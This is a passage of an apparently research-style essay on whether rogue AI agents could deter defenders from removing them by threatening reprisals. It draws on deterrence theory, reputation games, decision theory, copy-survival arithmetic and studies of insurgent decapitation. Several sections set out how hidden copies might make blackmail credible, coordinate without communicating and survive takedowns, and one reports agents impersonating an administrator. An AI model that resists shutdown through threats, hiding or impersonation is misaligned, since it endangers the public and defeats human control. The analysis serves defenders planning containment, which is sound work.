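Suppose the defenders see a 50% chance that a message comes from real agents, a 60% chance that those agents can do what they threaten, a 70% chance that the means survive the takedown and a 20% chance that the survivors use them. Multiplied together, these give a 4.2% chance of reprisal. If the threatened loss is $1 billion, the expected loss is $42 million, and a takedown worth $100 million should go ahead. If the defenders become 90% sure that the survivors will follow through, the chance rises to 18.9% and they should hold back. But if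 they also see a 10% chance of the same attack when they leave the agents alone, the takedown adds only 8.9 percentage points of risk, or $89 million in expected loss, and they should go ahead. The decision can therefore depend on commitment (whether the agents would carry out the threat) and assurance (whether they would refrain from attacking if left alone), which are also the hardest factors to check from outside.

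### Making the demand clear

Deterrence requires clear "red lines", as the Stimson Center (2025) argues about cyberattacks by states. Rogue agents would have trouble drawing one. Cloud companies cancel fraudulent accounts every day, often without knowing who or what is using them, so if agents demanded "stop removing us", the companies would not know which accounts they could still cancel. An unclear limit also encourages defenders to push past it in small steps. Schelling, in *The Art of Commitment*, compares this with a child told to stay out of the water who starts by dipping his feet in. Similarly, a company that cancels three accounts a day may never do anything that seems to justify a blackout in reprisal.

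Schelling separates deterrence from compellence, the use of a threat to make someone act or stop acting. Before a takedown, agents only need the defenders to do nothing. Once it has begun, they need the defenders to stop, and perhaps restore some accounts, by a deadline. The defenders cannot comply if the deadline is too short and have no reason to hurry without one. Compellence often requires starting the punishment and continuing it until the other side gives in, so the agents might have to do real damage before they could expect any concession. Their promise to stop is also harder to believe, because the defenders have not yet seen them keep such a promise.

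Rogue agents that send any message, including a threat, give up the possibility that the defenders will think they have gone. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) predicts that after authorities disable infrastructure to contain a rogue AI, the AI would probably not reveal itself, and the authorities would be tempted to switch everything back on. Agents that keep quiet in this way may outlast the takedown, but they don't deter anyone.

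### Why defenders may discount the threat

Some threats are believable with little argument. Schelling observes that when Churchill said the British would fight on the beaches, nobody imagined he had stayed up all night checking whether it was the right policy. Rogue agents' threat to strike during a takedown can be believable in the same way if striking would improve their chances of escape, because they would then have a reason to strike whether or not they had threatened to.

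A threat to punish the defenders afterwards is much weaker, since carrying it out cannot bring back the removed copies. Schelling illustrates the problem with a scene from the film *A High Wind in Jamaica*, in which a pirate captain holds a knife to a captive's throat to make him say where some money is hidden. The mate laughs because a dead man cannot tell them, and the captive knows it. Defenders who reason like the captive may go ahead with the removal even if they are sure the agents could do terrible harm.

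A threat of reprisal could be credible even if carrying it out would hurt the agents. Slantchev (2014), in *National Security Strategy*, argues that a credible threat doesn't have to hurt the opponent more than whoever carries it out. He describes three ways to make a threat credible: reducing one's own freedom of action, changing one's later payoffs and manipulating risk. Agents could in principle use all three, but each depends on conditions that rogue agents may not meet.

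### Giving up the choice

An army that burns the bridge behind it can no longer retreat, so its enemy has to decide whether to advance against soldiers who will certainly fight. Schelling calls this leaving the other side the "last clear chance" to avoid a collision. Another of his examples comes from Joseph Conrad's novel *The Secret Agent*, in which a chemist who supplies anarchists walks past the London police unharmed, with nitroglycerin in his jacket and his hand on the trigger. He explains that the explosive protects him only because the police believe he would use it.

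Any agent can write that it would do the same, whether or not it would. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) suggests that an advanced AI could make its blackmail more convincing by publicly changing its own goals so that it would want to carry out its threats. A rogue agent would have difficulty making such a change public, because defenders would have to inspect the new goals and confirm that the hidden copies share them. Present methods cannot reliably read a model's goals from its weights, and an agent that let defenders examine its copies would also be helping them find those copies.

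### Leaving something to chance

A threat can also work even if no one is sure to carry it out. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1980) imagines two people in a rowing boat. If one says, "Row, or I'll tip the boat over and drown us both", the other will not believe him, but if he starts rocking the boat so that it might tip over, the other has a reason to row. Schelling calls this a threat that leaves something to chance, because the person making it does not fully control the outcome. A state that would never choose nuclear war might still accept a 1% risk of one for each week that its opponent refuses to comply.

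A threat that creates only a risk of disaster avoids the problem of following through, since nobody has to make a suicidal decision at the end. It also does less harm when it fails. If the other side defies a threat of certain disaster, whoever made it must choose between disaster and humiliation, whereas with a 1-in-20 chance of disaster both sides usually escape. But the risk has to be real, because talk alone convinces nobody, and a real risk may end in disaster even while the other side is giving in.

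A takedown can carry this kind of risk even if the agents make no threat. If agents are deep inside a hospital's network, removing them may break something that patients depend on, even if no agent decides to cause harm. The agents could benefit if that risk makes defenders cautious.

Schelling warns that surviving one round of Russian roulette does not show that the game is safe. If each takedown carried a 5% risk of serious harm, there would still be about a 60% chance that ten in a row caused none. A short record of takedowns without serious harm would therefore be weak evidence that the next one is safe.

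### Automatic retaliation and the Perimeter system

In 1959, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev told the American diplomat Averell Harriman that if the United States sent tanks to defend its position in Berlin, "Our rockets will fly automatically." According to Harriman, Khrushchev's colleagues repeated the last word in chorus. Schelling, who retells the story, doubts a responsible government could rely on performances like this, and suspects Khrushchev may not have had missiles able to reach Washington then.

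The Soviet Union later built something closer to what Khrushchev had described. Beudot, in *Nuclear Nihilism, Creating the Soviet Dead Hand*, calls the system, known as Perimeter, "fail-deadly". If it detected a nuclear attack, it would order the launch of land-based missiles automatically or semi-automatically, depending on its setting, even if the attack had killed the leadership. ABC News' *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?* describes how it worked:

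1. Officials switched the system on during a crisis.
2. It monitored seismic, radiation and air-pressure sensors for signs of a nuclear explosion.
3. If it found them, it tried to contact political and military leaders.
4. If it could not reach them, it moved towards retaliation.

Even then, ABC News adds, the process was not totally automatic.

Perimeter was meant to counter decapitation, in which an attacker kills the people who would order the response. But the Soviet Union kept it secret, and a secret system cannot deter an opponent who has never heard of it. Gartzke and Lindsay (2016), in *Thermonuclear Cyberwar*, make this point with the film *Dr. Strangelove*, where a doomsday machine fails to prevent an attack because the Soviets have not yet announced it. In a Wired article quoted in WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again*, two Soviet insiders, Yarynich and Zheleznyakov, said Perimeter was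 built for a different reason, to restrain Soviet leaders. A leader who knew that the country could always hit back would feel less pressure to launch on a doubtful warning.

The same reasoning could apply to agents. If they were confident that some copies could retaliate later, they would have less reason to strike early, before the defenders removed their access. It is more doubtful that automatic retaliation would also deter the defenders. They would have to know about it, and then they could search for it and disable it. They would also have to believe that it would do nothing if they held back, but a power failure or a company closing an unpaid account might set it off. With a 2% chance of a false alarm each month, the chance of at least one over two years is about 38%. Defenders who expected a false alarm would have less to gain by leaving the agents alone, and might prefer to act while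 they could still prepare the likely victims.

### Reputation and the chain-store game

The standard analysis of how a reputation for carrying out threats might deter later defenders began with *The Chain Store Paradox* (Selten, 1974), which describes a chain store that faces possible competitors one after another. Each competitor decides whether to enter the market, and the chain then decides whether to share the market or start a price war that hurts both. Starting a price war early looks sensible because it should deter later competitors.

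The payoffs below come from Kreps and Wilson's (1982) version in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, with agents replacing the chain and a series of defenders replacing its competitors. Here *a* is greater than 1, and *b* is between 0 and 1.

| What happens | Defender's payoff | Agents' payoff |
|---|---|---|
| The defender holds back | 0 | *a* |
| The defender attacks and the agents do not retaliate | *b* | 0 |
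| The defender attacks and the agents retaliate | *b* − 1 | −1 |

A reprisal does 1 unit of damage to the defender, so *b* is the benefit of a takedown divided by the damage from a reprisal, or *B*/*H*. A defender should attack when the chance of retaliation is below *b*, which is the deterrence condition again.

Selten's argument starts from the last takedown. There are no later defenders to deter, and retaliating would only lower the agents' payoff by 1, so they don't retaliate. The last defender foresees this and attacks. In the second-to-last takedown, a reprisal could not change what the last defender will do, so the agents again do nothing and the defender again attacks. The same reasoning applies to every earlier takedown, so the agents never retaliate and every defender attacks. Selten called this a paradox because the logic seems sound, yet few people would expect the chain store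 to behave that way.

Kreps and Wilson found that the result fails if defenders see even a very small chance that the agents are vengeful, meaning that they enjoy retaliating. Ordinary agents then have a reason to act as if they were vengeful. With *n* takedowns left, a defender holds back if it thinks the chance that the agents are vengeful is above *b*ⁿ. If *b* is one half, a chance of one in 1,000 is enough to deter every defender while more than ten takedowns remain.

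The number ten comes from how defenders' beliefs change. A defender attacks only if it thinks the chance of retaliation is at most one half. If the agents then retaliate, the next defender's estimate that they are vengeful at least doubles. Ten doublings would take an estimate of one in 1,000 above 100%, so only the last few defenders can find it worthwhile to attack. The threat weakens near the end. With three takedowns left and a 10% estimate that the agents are vengeful, ordinary agents would retaliate one time in three. The total chance of retaliation is then 40%, so the defender attacks. If the agents do retaliate, the next defender's estimate rises to 25%.

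Milgrom and Roberts (1982), in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, reach a similar result with a model in which competitors instead suspect that the chain may be following a simple fixed rule, such as always fighting. This assumption fits AI agents well, because defenders often cannot tell what habits a model learned in training. As the suspicion becomes very small, the chance of a price war shrinks towards zero, but the threat keeps some of its power to deter. If agents have never retaliated, the reason may therefore be that nobody has challenged them. A challenge they left unanswered would be far more informative, because in Kreps and Wilson's model a single failure to retaliate shows that the agents are not vengeful, and every later defender attacks.

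The game fits takedowns imperfectly because the chain survives every price war, while a successful takedown removes the agents. Kreps and Wilson show that a chain gives in at once if it values the next round at less than 1/(*a* + 1) as much as the present one. A low chance of surviving until the next takedown would lead agents to discount it in much the same way. If *a* is 2, agents with less than a one-in-three chance of lasting that long have little reason to build a reputation for retaliating. They have more reason to do so against a campaign that removes a few hundred agents at a time than against one likely to remove nearly all of them at once.

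Defenders can also weaken a reputation for retaliating by sharing what they know. Kreps and Wilson credit Milgrom with the observation that a chain store's threat to fight new competitors can work even if every competitor privately knows the chain would rather not fight, as long as each is unsure whether the others know it. Logs showing that a population of agents has no desire for revenge would therefore weaken the threat more if all the defenders had them and knew that the others did too.

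### Copies that settle on a policy in advance

Some decision theorists think an agent can commit itself without giving up the option to back out. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) discusses a traveller stranded in a desert. A driver who is good at predicting people will help only if he predicts that the traveller will pay on reaching town. Under causal decision theory, an agent chooses the act with the best consequences from then on. The traveller would not pay once safely in town, so the driver leaves. Under functional decision theory, an agent chooses as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure wherever that procedure appears, including in the driver's prediction. That traveller would pay, so the driver gives them a ride. If the predictor is accurate, choosing this way works like a public commitment, but the agent doesn't have to do anything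 beforehand to make it.

Whether the agents gain from a policy of retaliating depends on how well the defenders can predict what they would do. Suppose being left alone is worth 100 to the agents and carrying out a reprisal loses them 50. The defenders predict correctly, with probability *r*, whether the agents would retaliate. They hold back if they expect a reprisal and go ahead with the removal otherwise. A policy of retaliating is then worth 100*r* − 50(1 − *r*) to the agents, and a policy of never retaliating is worth 100(1 − *r*). Retaliating is the better policy if *r* is above 60%. If the defenders predict no better than a coin toss, the agents do better with a policy of never retaliating, which is worth 50 rather than 25.

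Defenders might predict the agents' behavior well if a developer still has the same model and can observe it in simulated takedowns. But accurate testing would also give agents of this kind more reason to adopt a policy of retaliation, because it would make them easier to predict.

Copies of one model might settle on the same policy without communicating, because each could expect the others to reason as it does. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) tested a simpler version of this idea with language models playing games such as the prisoner's dilemma. In that game, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The models cooperated more when told the other player was similar to them. A second language model checked their written reasoning for 17 possible justifications. "Superrational" reasoning, which assumes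 that a similar player will make the same choice, became more common as similarity increased and appeared in up to 96% of cases. The models mostly presented cooperation as the best choice for themselves and seldom mentioned the welfare of both players.

Copies of present models could therefore plausibly coordinate without communicating. But the experiment offers no evidence that a model would carry out a threat after it had failed. A player who cooperates expects to benefit from the other player's matching choice, whereas a survivor that retaliates after a takedown makes a sacrifice for a policy that has already failed to protect it.

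### How many copies survive

These remedies work only if something survives to retaliate. If 1,000 hidden copies each have an independent 0.5% chance of surviving, five survive on average, and the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰, or 99.3%.

The agents have a second-strike capability only if a surviving copy has access to something that could do serious damage. If only 100 of 1,000 copies have that access, and each has a 0.5% chance of surviving, the chance that at least one of them survives is 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰, or 39%. The takedown may also cut off a surviving copy's access.

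The 99.3% figure also holds only if each copy's survival is independent of the others'. Suppose all the copies share a weakness, such as a payment method or a recognisable pattern in their network traffic, and the defenders have a 90% chance of discovering it and removing every copy. If they don't discover it, each copy has a 5% chance of surviving. Each copy's overall chance is still 0.5%, but the chance that at least one survives is now no more than 10%.

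| How the copies fail | Chance that one copy survives | Chance that any of 1,000 survives |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 0.5% | 99.3% |
| Together if the defenders find a shared weakness (90% likely), otherwise independently | 0.5% | 10% |
| Always together | 0.5% | 0.5% |

Nuclear states protect themselves from this problem by using different kinds of launcher. Gartzke and Lindsay note that this diversity makes a second-strike force more likely to survive without making a first strike deadlier. Agents could similarly spread across providers, countries and models, but different models would be less able to predict one another's policy than identical copies are. Identical copies are also more likely to share a fatal weakness, so the similarity that makes their threat of retaliation coherent may also make it easier to remove their means of retaliating.

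### Capabilities that expire once revealed

Cyberattacks are hard to threaten credibly because they depend on secrecy, which Gartzke and Lindsay describe as a commitment problem. If attackers give enough detail to convince a target, the target can usually fix the flaw, but if they keep the details vague, the threat looks like a bluff. A state can show its missiles to the world, by contrast, without making them much less dangerous. The malware Stuxnet, which attacked Iran's uranium enrichment, took years and hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, but a fix was available within weeks of its discovery.

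Agents that threaten a water company would face the same choice. If they named the system they had entered, the company would know where to look, but if they gave no specifics, it could not tell them from someone who had no access. Waiting would not help much either, because *A Matter of Time* argues that cyberweapons can do harm only for a limited time. How long one lasts depends partly on the flaw it uses, the access it needs and what it does after it gets in. A routine software update by the water company may therefore leave an agent unable to carry out its threat.

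There are exceptions. Ransomware can succeed when paying costs less than investigating or reinstalling the system. A victim may also be unable to close some kinds of access quickly enough, such as an implant in hardware that is hard to reach. An article in War on the Rocks proposes that attackers can sacrifice one technique, which defenders could block after seeing it, to suggest how many others they have. This would suit agents that discover new flaws faster than companies repair old ones, since they could replace the ones they reveal. Agents that depend on a few stolen passwords might use up most of them in a demonstration.

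Experiments with people suggest that cyber threats have a limited deterrent effect even when they are believable. *Can Cyber Operations Be Deterred?* (Booth and Reddie, 2026) reports on Tantalus, a wargame that 1,090 people played in 394 games. Players chose an action, received any threats from the others, and could then change their action, so the researchers could see attacks that a threat had prevented. Threats of cyberattack made players change their action less often than nuclear threats did. Booth and Reddie attribute the gap to how people perceive cyber threats rather than to doubts about whether the other side could carry them out. The result applies only loosely to a cloud company removing unwanted programs, because the players represented rival states, which have more to lose from a confrontation.

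### Impostors

Criminals, pranksters and hostile governments could all send threats in the name of rogue agents. Suppose one message in 20 is genuine, and the agents would carry out 40% of their threats. Each message then has a 2% chance of leading to a reprisal, and a takedown worth $100 million should go ahead unless the threatened damage exceeds $5 billion. If defenders gave in to weaker threats, anyone who wanted to protect a criminal server could stop a takedown by emailing a threat.

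Agents can also pose as people. *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (Moody, 2026) describes how OpenAI's agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board. Some made edits under an administrator's name, and one account imitated that name by replacing a Latin "e" with a nearly identical Cyrillic letter. Agents that do this could pose as criminals or as the defenders' colleagues, which would make later messages from agents, criminals or colleagues harder to trust.

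A digital signature can show that two messages came from the same sender, but not that the sender is an AI or has access to a power grid. An attack the sender announced in advance would be much better proof. But it would also begin the harm that the threat was meant to make unnecessary, and show the victims which access to cut off.

### Factions

Even a genuine message may represent only some of the agents. One group might promise to leave hospitals alone if the takedown stops, while another continues to attack them. Suppose removing all the agents is worth $100 million, apart from the benefit of preventing future attacks, and the second group has a 20% chance of causing $1 billion in damage if left running. Stopping that group adds $200 million to the value of the takedown. If the first group threatens a $1 billion reprisal, the takedown now has to raise the chance of that reprisal by 30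 percentage points, rather than 10, before it stops being worthwhile. The first group cannot lower that threshold by keeping its own promise.

The defenders have factions too, so a company in Singapore may keep deleting agents after every American company has stopped, perhaps without having heard of the threat. Agents that had promised to retaliate without fail would then have to attack over something most of the defenders could not prevent, or show that they were bluffing. Schelling recommends threatening a risk of retaliation instead of a certainty when an opponent may not control everyone on its side. The smaller threat can still influence those able to stop, and it does less damage if someone else carries on.

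Promises also become less convincing as a population grows. Myerson argues that weak countries mostly have trouble persuading others of their resolve, while powerful ones have more trouble persuading others of their restraint. A few dozen cornered agents may struggle to convince anyone that they can do much harm. A population that doubles every month might easily convince defenders that it can, but defenders would also expect it to demand more once it had doubled again, which would give them a reason to fight now instead of making a concession.

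### Governments that refuse to bargain

Governments may decide never to give in to threats from agents, even when giving in would do less harm in a particular case. *Functional Decision Theory* (2017) explains the appeal of this policy with a blackmailer who can predict how each victim will respond. The blackmailer demands $1,000 only from people who would pay, so someone who would refuse never receives a demand. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) argues more generally that an agent should sometimes choose the policy that works best across all the situations it might face, even if that policy looks worse in one of them.

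Both sides can reason this way. Agents may settle on a policy of always retaliating, and a government on a policy of always going ahead with the takedown. If neither learns of the other's policy in time, the takedown and the reprisal both happen. Kreps and Wilson examine a similar contest in which each side is unsure how tough the other is. The contest becomes a game of chicken, and both sides may accept repeated losses because giving in once would reveal weakness for the rest of the game.

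Domestic politics makes governments more likely to refuse a rogue AI's demands. Myerson observes that voters readily understand why a leader must carry out threats, but may see a leader who reassures an adversary as weak. Reassuring a rogue AI would probably be even less popular. Human groups that attack civilians have also rarely won concessions by doing so, so agents that learned from that record would have little reason to expect success. But officials who refuse in public may still privately delay a takedown while hospitals disconnect their most vulnerable equipment, and the agents could take the delay as a sign that their threat had worked.

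Refusing to concede can discourage only agents that can take the refusal into account. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) argues that people may be unable to deter a powerful rogue AI, because deterrence requires an adversary that perceives threats, weighs the costs and changes its behaviour to avoid punishment. An agent that retaliates out of a habit left by its training does none of this. Refusal also does not remove the motive for a last-resort strike or for revenge, because agents that attack for those reasons are not seeking a concession.

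## Comparing with insurgencies that lost their leaders

Game theory can identify when a cornered group would gain by attacking, but only past cases can show how often such groups do. The largest collection of cases concerns insurgent and terrorist groups whose leaders a government killed or captured, a tactic known as decapitation. Researchers disagree about what it achieves, in large part because they measured different things. Jenna Jordan concluded in *When Heads Roll* (2009) that it does not work and often prolongs a group's life, according to University of Chicago Magazine's *Rethinking the rolling heads*. Price's *Targeting Top Terrorists* (2012) found that groups that lose a leader are much more likely to end, and Johnston's *Does Decapitation Work?* (2012) found that governments that use the tactic are more likely to win. But Rigterink's *The Wane of Command* (2020) found that groups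 attack more often in the months after a drone kills one of their leaders.

### What the studies measure

Losing a leader can change whether a group survives, how many attacks it carries out and whom it attacks, and these outcomes can move in different directions. Suppose a group carries out 10 attacks a month and has a 2% chance of breaking up at the end of each month. After its leader is killed, the chance of breaking up rises to 6%, but the group carries out 16 attacks a month for as long as it lasts. Its expected remaining life falls from 50 months to 17, and its expected total number of attacks from 500 to about 270. In the first six months, however, the expected number of attacks rises from 57 to 83. The killing would therefore look like a success to a researcher measuring survival but a failure to one counting attacks over those six months. If the group also switched from attacking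 army posts to attacking markets, neither measure would capture that change, which would matter most to the public.

Price prefers to measure group survival because records of attacks are incomplete. The Global Terrorism Database, compiled from news reports, attributes 36% of attacks to unknown groups. But the first weeks matter most to someone planning a takedown, and survival rates show little about what happens then.

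| Study | Cases | Comparison | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jordan, 2009 | 298 incidents, 1945–2004 | Groups that kept their leaders | Two years of inactivity followed 17% of incidents |
| Price | 207 terrorist groups, 1970–2008 | Groups that kept their leaders | Groups were 3.6 to 6.7 times as likely to end |
| Johnston | 118 attempts on leaders, from 90 counterinsurgency campaigns, 1975–2003 | Failed attempts | The war was 27 percentage points more likely to end that year |
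| Rigterink | 45 drone strikes on leaders, from data on 13 groups, 2004–2015 | Strikes that missed | Attacks rose by 48% to 70% in three of the next six months |

### Whether groups survive

Jordan counted a decapitation as successful only if the group then stayed inactive for two years. She also found that groups that lost their leaders were less likely to collapse than groups that kept them, especially if they were older, larger or religious. That comparison may understate how well the tactic works, since governments probably make the most effort to kill the leaders of groups that are hardest to destroy.

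Price considers two years too short a test, so he follows each group until it ends or his data run out. He estimates how much losing a leader multiplies a group's risk of ending in a given year. In the model that lets this effect change with a group's age, the multiplier for a group *t* years old is *e*^(2.17 − 0.073*t*). That is about 8.8 at the start and 4.2 after ten years, and Price thinks the effect may have disappeared by about the twentieth year. Even so, only 40 of 131 groups ended within two years of losing a leader.

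Jordan (2012), responding to Price and Johnston in *Article Review 15*, objects that if a group collapses ten years after its leader's death, something else may have caused the collapse. Bad management might also cause a group both to lose its leader and to fall apart. Price tests this by looking at groups whose leaders died of illness or in accidents, and finds that they were also 2.5 times as likely to end. The estimate is only marginally significant, but it suggests that losing a leader can break a group even when no enemy caused the loss.

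The two researchers also disagree about which groups are fragile. Price finds religious groups almost five times as likely as nationalist ones to end after losing a leader, whereas Jordan's 2009 study ranked religious groups as the most resistant. This disagreement makes it risky to predict how a new kind of group will behave by matching it to a category in one of these datasets.

Jordan (2014), in *Attacking the Leader, Missing the Mark*, attributes groups' survival after losing a leader to bureaucracy and local support. Older and larger groups tend to have offices and procedures for choosing a successor. She used this theory to predict that Osama bin Laden's death would not cause a significant decline in al-Qaida. IMLebanon's *decapitating terrorist groups very often backfires* reports that she counted 109 US strikes on al-Qaida's leadership between 2001 and 2011, while attacks by the group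 and its affiliates rose steadily. The core group's attacks became less deadly, while its affiliates' attacks became deadlier. These trends don't show that the strikes caused the rise, because the United States may have struck more often as the network grew.

For a later book, Jordan collected 1,276 cases from 1970 to 2016. According to a review from NDU Press (2023), she found that removing the top leader reduced a group's activity more than removing people in the tier below did. Islamist groups were nearly three times as likely as others to resume attacks within a year.

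### Using failed attempts as a comparison

Governments may go after a leader when they are already winning, or when an insurgency is growing and they are desperate, so a before-and-after comparison mixes the effect of the killing with the circumstances that led to it. Johnston therefore compares attempts that succeeded with attempts that failed, since luck often decides whether an attempt succeeds. During the American hunt for the Mexican rebel Pancho Villa in 1916, for example, infiltrators poisoned his coffee. Villa reportedly drank at least half of it and suffered only a minor illness.

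Wars were 27 percentage points more likely to end in years when the government removed a leader than in years when it tried and failed, and the government was 32 points more likely to win. These are large effects, given that only about 9% of campaigns ended in a typical year. The evidence that removing leaders reduces attacks is weaker. Johnston's simplest estimate shows a small rise in attacks that could easily be due to chance. The estimate becomes a fall of roughly half only after he adjusts for region and the type of attempt.

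Rigterink applied the same idea to drone strikes in Pakistan's tribal areas, but tracked each group monthly. She compared the change in a group's attacks after a hit with the change after a miss, allowing for lasting differences between groups and for trends over time. In the worst-affected months after a hit, a group that would otherwise have carried out 10 attacks carried out 15 to 17. She tested this result in many ways, but it depends on only 15 deaths across five groups, and six of those deaths were in al-Qaida.

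Differences between the studies may partly explain their findings. Johnston counts attacks by the year, so a surge lasting a few months could be hidden in a lower annual total. He studied the most powerful figure in each insurgency, whereas only two of the 15 leaders killed in Rigterink's data had ever been first in command. His cases are worldwide and include captures, while hers are all drone strikes on groups that tend to split. A government could therefore improve its chance of winning the war and still face several months of increased attacks. The studies conflict on whether attacks rise or fall, and nobody has tested both methods on the same groups over the same period.

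Comparing successful and failed attempts on leaders also hides any effect of the attempt itself. If a group attacks 10 times a month when left alone and 15 times a month after any attempt on its leader, successful or not, the comparison would show no effect, even though each attempt raised attacks by half. Jordan notes in her response that a failed strike may kill relatives or other civilians and add to the motive for revenge. Johnston compared failed attempts with similar years that had no attempt and found no significant effect, but this check covered only whether the war ended and who won it. How many attacks a failed attempt provokes is a more useful question for someone deciding whether to begin a takedown, and it remains largely unanswered.

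### Retaliation and lost restraint

A rise in attacks after a leader's death is sometimes retaliation. After the killing of Yahya Ayyash, the chief bomb maker of the Palestinian group Hamas, four bus bombings killed more than 50 people. Jordan cites these as a direct response. Johnston doubts that such reactions are common, because militants usually calculate instead of acting on emotion, and some of a leader's own followers may have told the government where to find him. Jordan replies that retaliation can also be calculated. A quick attack needs only a few people and shows that the group still functions.

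The same rise could occur without any wish to retaliate. Subordinates may have wanted to attack civilians all along, and the leader may have been stopping them. Economists call this a principal-agent problem, in which someone who gives orders cannot fully control the people who carry them out. Leaders keep control by communicating and punishing disobedience, and both can reveal their location. Pressure on leaders can therefore weaken their control even before anyone dies. In Pakistan, leaders who feared drones avoided phones, stopped attending meetings and lost touch with their fighters for months. A successor usually starts with less control than the leader who died.

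Rigterink reviews several reasons why leaders might be more restrained than their followers. Leaders have had longer to learn that killing civilians loses public support. Groups recruit fighters partly for their willingness to use violence, and fighters may gain loot or promotion from an attack. A study of more than 1,300 members of radical groups in the United States found that leaders were less prone to violence than followers. Al-Qaida's leaders repeatedly told their branch in Iraq to stop beheadings and other tactics that were losing it support, but the branch ignored them.

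The most direct evidence concerns the choice of target. Schneier (2015), in *Understanding the Organizational Failures of Terrorist Organizations*, reproduces a summary of work by Max Abrahms and Philip Potter that combines three kinds of evidence:

- In the Middle East and North Africa, groups without centralised leadership were more prone to attack civilians.
- In the border region of Afghanistan and Pakistan, groups became much less selective about their targets after drone strikes weakened their leadership.
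- During the Palestinian uprising that began in 2000, pressure on the leaders of the al-Aqsa Martyrs Brigade let junior members act on incentives they already had to attack civilians.

Abrahms and Mierau (2017) compared hits with misses and also found a shift towards civilian targets. Rigterink notes that, because of their data, they had to treat every group in the Afghanistan-Pakistan area as one, so their result depends on hits being equally likely throughout the period. She found that hits became more likely over the years, which could distort the result. Her own data, which separate the groups, show a similar shift.

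She also tested what else each explanation predicts.

| Prediction | Explanation it supports | What Rigterink found |
|---|---|---|
| More attacks soon after the strike | Retaliation or a show of strength | No |
| More attacks on military targets | Retaliation or a show of strength | Yes |
| More attacks that the group claims | Retaliation or a show of strength | Yes |
| More attacks on civilian and private targets | Lost restraint | Yes |
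| More attacks that the group does not claim | Lost restraint | Yes |
| More infighting and splitting | Lost restraint | Yes |
| A larger effect in centrally controlled groups | Lost restraint | Yes |

She concludes that lost restraint explains the results better than retaliation does, although both may have contributed. These data cannot distinguish revenge from a show of strength, because both would produce prompt, openly claimed attacks on difficult targets. Whether attacks come from retaliation or lost restraint matters to defenders, because a group that attacks to stop a campaign may stop if the campaign does. Followers who have escaped their leader's control have made no demand, and there may be nobody left who could order them to stop.

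### Whether attacking civilians wins concessions

Leaders have good reason to restrain their followers if attacks on civilians rarely work. In *Why Terrorism Does Not Work* (2006), Abrahms examined 28 groups on the US list of foreign terrorist organisations and found that they achieved only 7% of their 42 policy objectives. Groups that attacked civilians more often than military targets consistently failed, whatever they demanded. Abrahms argues that when a group kills civilians, the public infers that it wants to destroy their society, and so sees little point in granting a demand that might otherwise have been negotiable.

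Critics have offered counterexamples. William Rose and Rysia Murphy argued in *Does Terrorism Ever Work?* (2007) that the Madrid train bombings of 2004 helped bring Spanish troops home from Iraq. Jakana Thomas found in *Rewarding Bad Behavior* (2014) that in African civil wars, governments were more likely to negotiate with rebels who carried out more terrorist attacks, and offered them more concessions. A group may also attack civilians to attract recruits or wreck a peace process, so an attack can serve its purpose without changing government policy.

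Most of this evidence concerns large political demands, such as a troop withdrawal or a new state, but agents being taken down might want only a six-hour delay. The evidence is therefore stronger against a long campaign of reprisals than against a single act of extortion. Abrahms's explanation still applies if the agents have killed people, since the public would probably stop believing that they wanted only a delay.

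### When the defenders harm bystanders

A common argument for precise targeting is that indiscriminate force creates new enemies. Jason Lyall tested it in *Does Indiscriminate Violence Incite Insurgent Attacks?* (2009), using Russian artillery fire in Chechnya between 2000 and 2005. Much of the fire was close to random, so he could pair shelled villages with similar unshelled ones. Insurgent attacks fell by 24% in the shelled villages relative to the others. Deadlier or more destructive shelling did not lead to more attacks either.

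This surprising result may not hold elsewhere. Matthew Kocher, Thomas Pepinsky and Stathis Kalyvas (2011) found that American bombing of populated areas in the Vietnam War shifted control of those areas towards the Viet Cong. A count of attacks near a village can also miss a young man who leaves to join the insurgents and fights elsewhere a year later. Rigterink found no sign that drone strikes that killed civilians led to more attacks, though estimates of civilian deaths in Pakistan are unreliable. Backlash therefore seems to depend on the conflict and on how researchers measure it.

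### Two endings: Peru and Sri Lanka

Johnston's list of successful decapitations includes Abimael Guzmán of Peru's Shining Path, in 1992, and Velupillai Prabhakaran of Sri Lanka's Tamil Tigers, in 2009, though the two groups ended very differently.

Guzmán led a Maoist insurgency that had killed thousands of people and was bombing the capital. In September 1992, after a long surveillance operation, police arrested him in a house in Lima without killing anyone. Price cites a description of him as so afraid of a coup that he had prepared no successor. His call for peace talks from prison a year later split the movement, and one faction fought on under Óscar Ramírez until the authorities captured him in 1999. The group still massacred dozens of people in the central jungle in August 1993, but its bid for power was over, and violence fell steeply during the following years. A 1992 law also offered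 lighter sentences to members who gave themselves up, and thousands used it. Followers could therefore stop fighting without expecting to die, and Guzmán could tell them to stop because police had captured him alive.

The Tamil Tigers still had their leader until almost the end of the war. By early 2009, the Sri Lankan army had driven them into a shrinking strip of the northeast coast, along with about 300,000 civilians. A UN panel of experts reported in 2011 that the Tigers had refused to let these people leave, shot some who tried, forced others to fight and fired artillery from among them. It also found credible allegations that the army had shelled hospitals and zones it had declared safe, and attributed most of the civilian deaths in the last phase to government shelling. In February 2009, the Tigers sent two light aircraft on a suicide attack against the capital, Colombo. The government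 rejected calls for a ceasefire and demanded surrender. In the last days, several senior Tigers tried to surrender and died, reportedly killed by soldiers.

The Tigers' conduct looks more like last-resort violence than revenge. Most of the harm they did in those months helped them hold out, because they used civilians as a shield and a source of fighters. The Colombo raid may also have been a last resort, but the group had used suicide attacks for two decades and may have just been continuing to do so. After the defeat, neither supporters abroad nor any surviving members in Sri Lanka mounted a sustained campaign of reprisals.

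These two cases cannot show that assurance made the difference, because the groups also differed in other ways. The Tigers were a near-conventional army defending territory, and the Shining Path was a smaller guerrilla force whose leader the police took by surprise. Still, the cases fit the argument about assurance. The Shining Path, whose members could surrender, faded over several years. The Tigers saw no safe way out and used everyone within reach to delay their defeat.

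### Which findings carry over to AI agents

Many of these findings depend on facts about people that may not hold for AI agents.

| Finding about human groups | What it depends on | How far it applies to agents |
|---|---|---|
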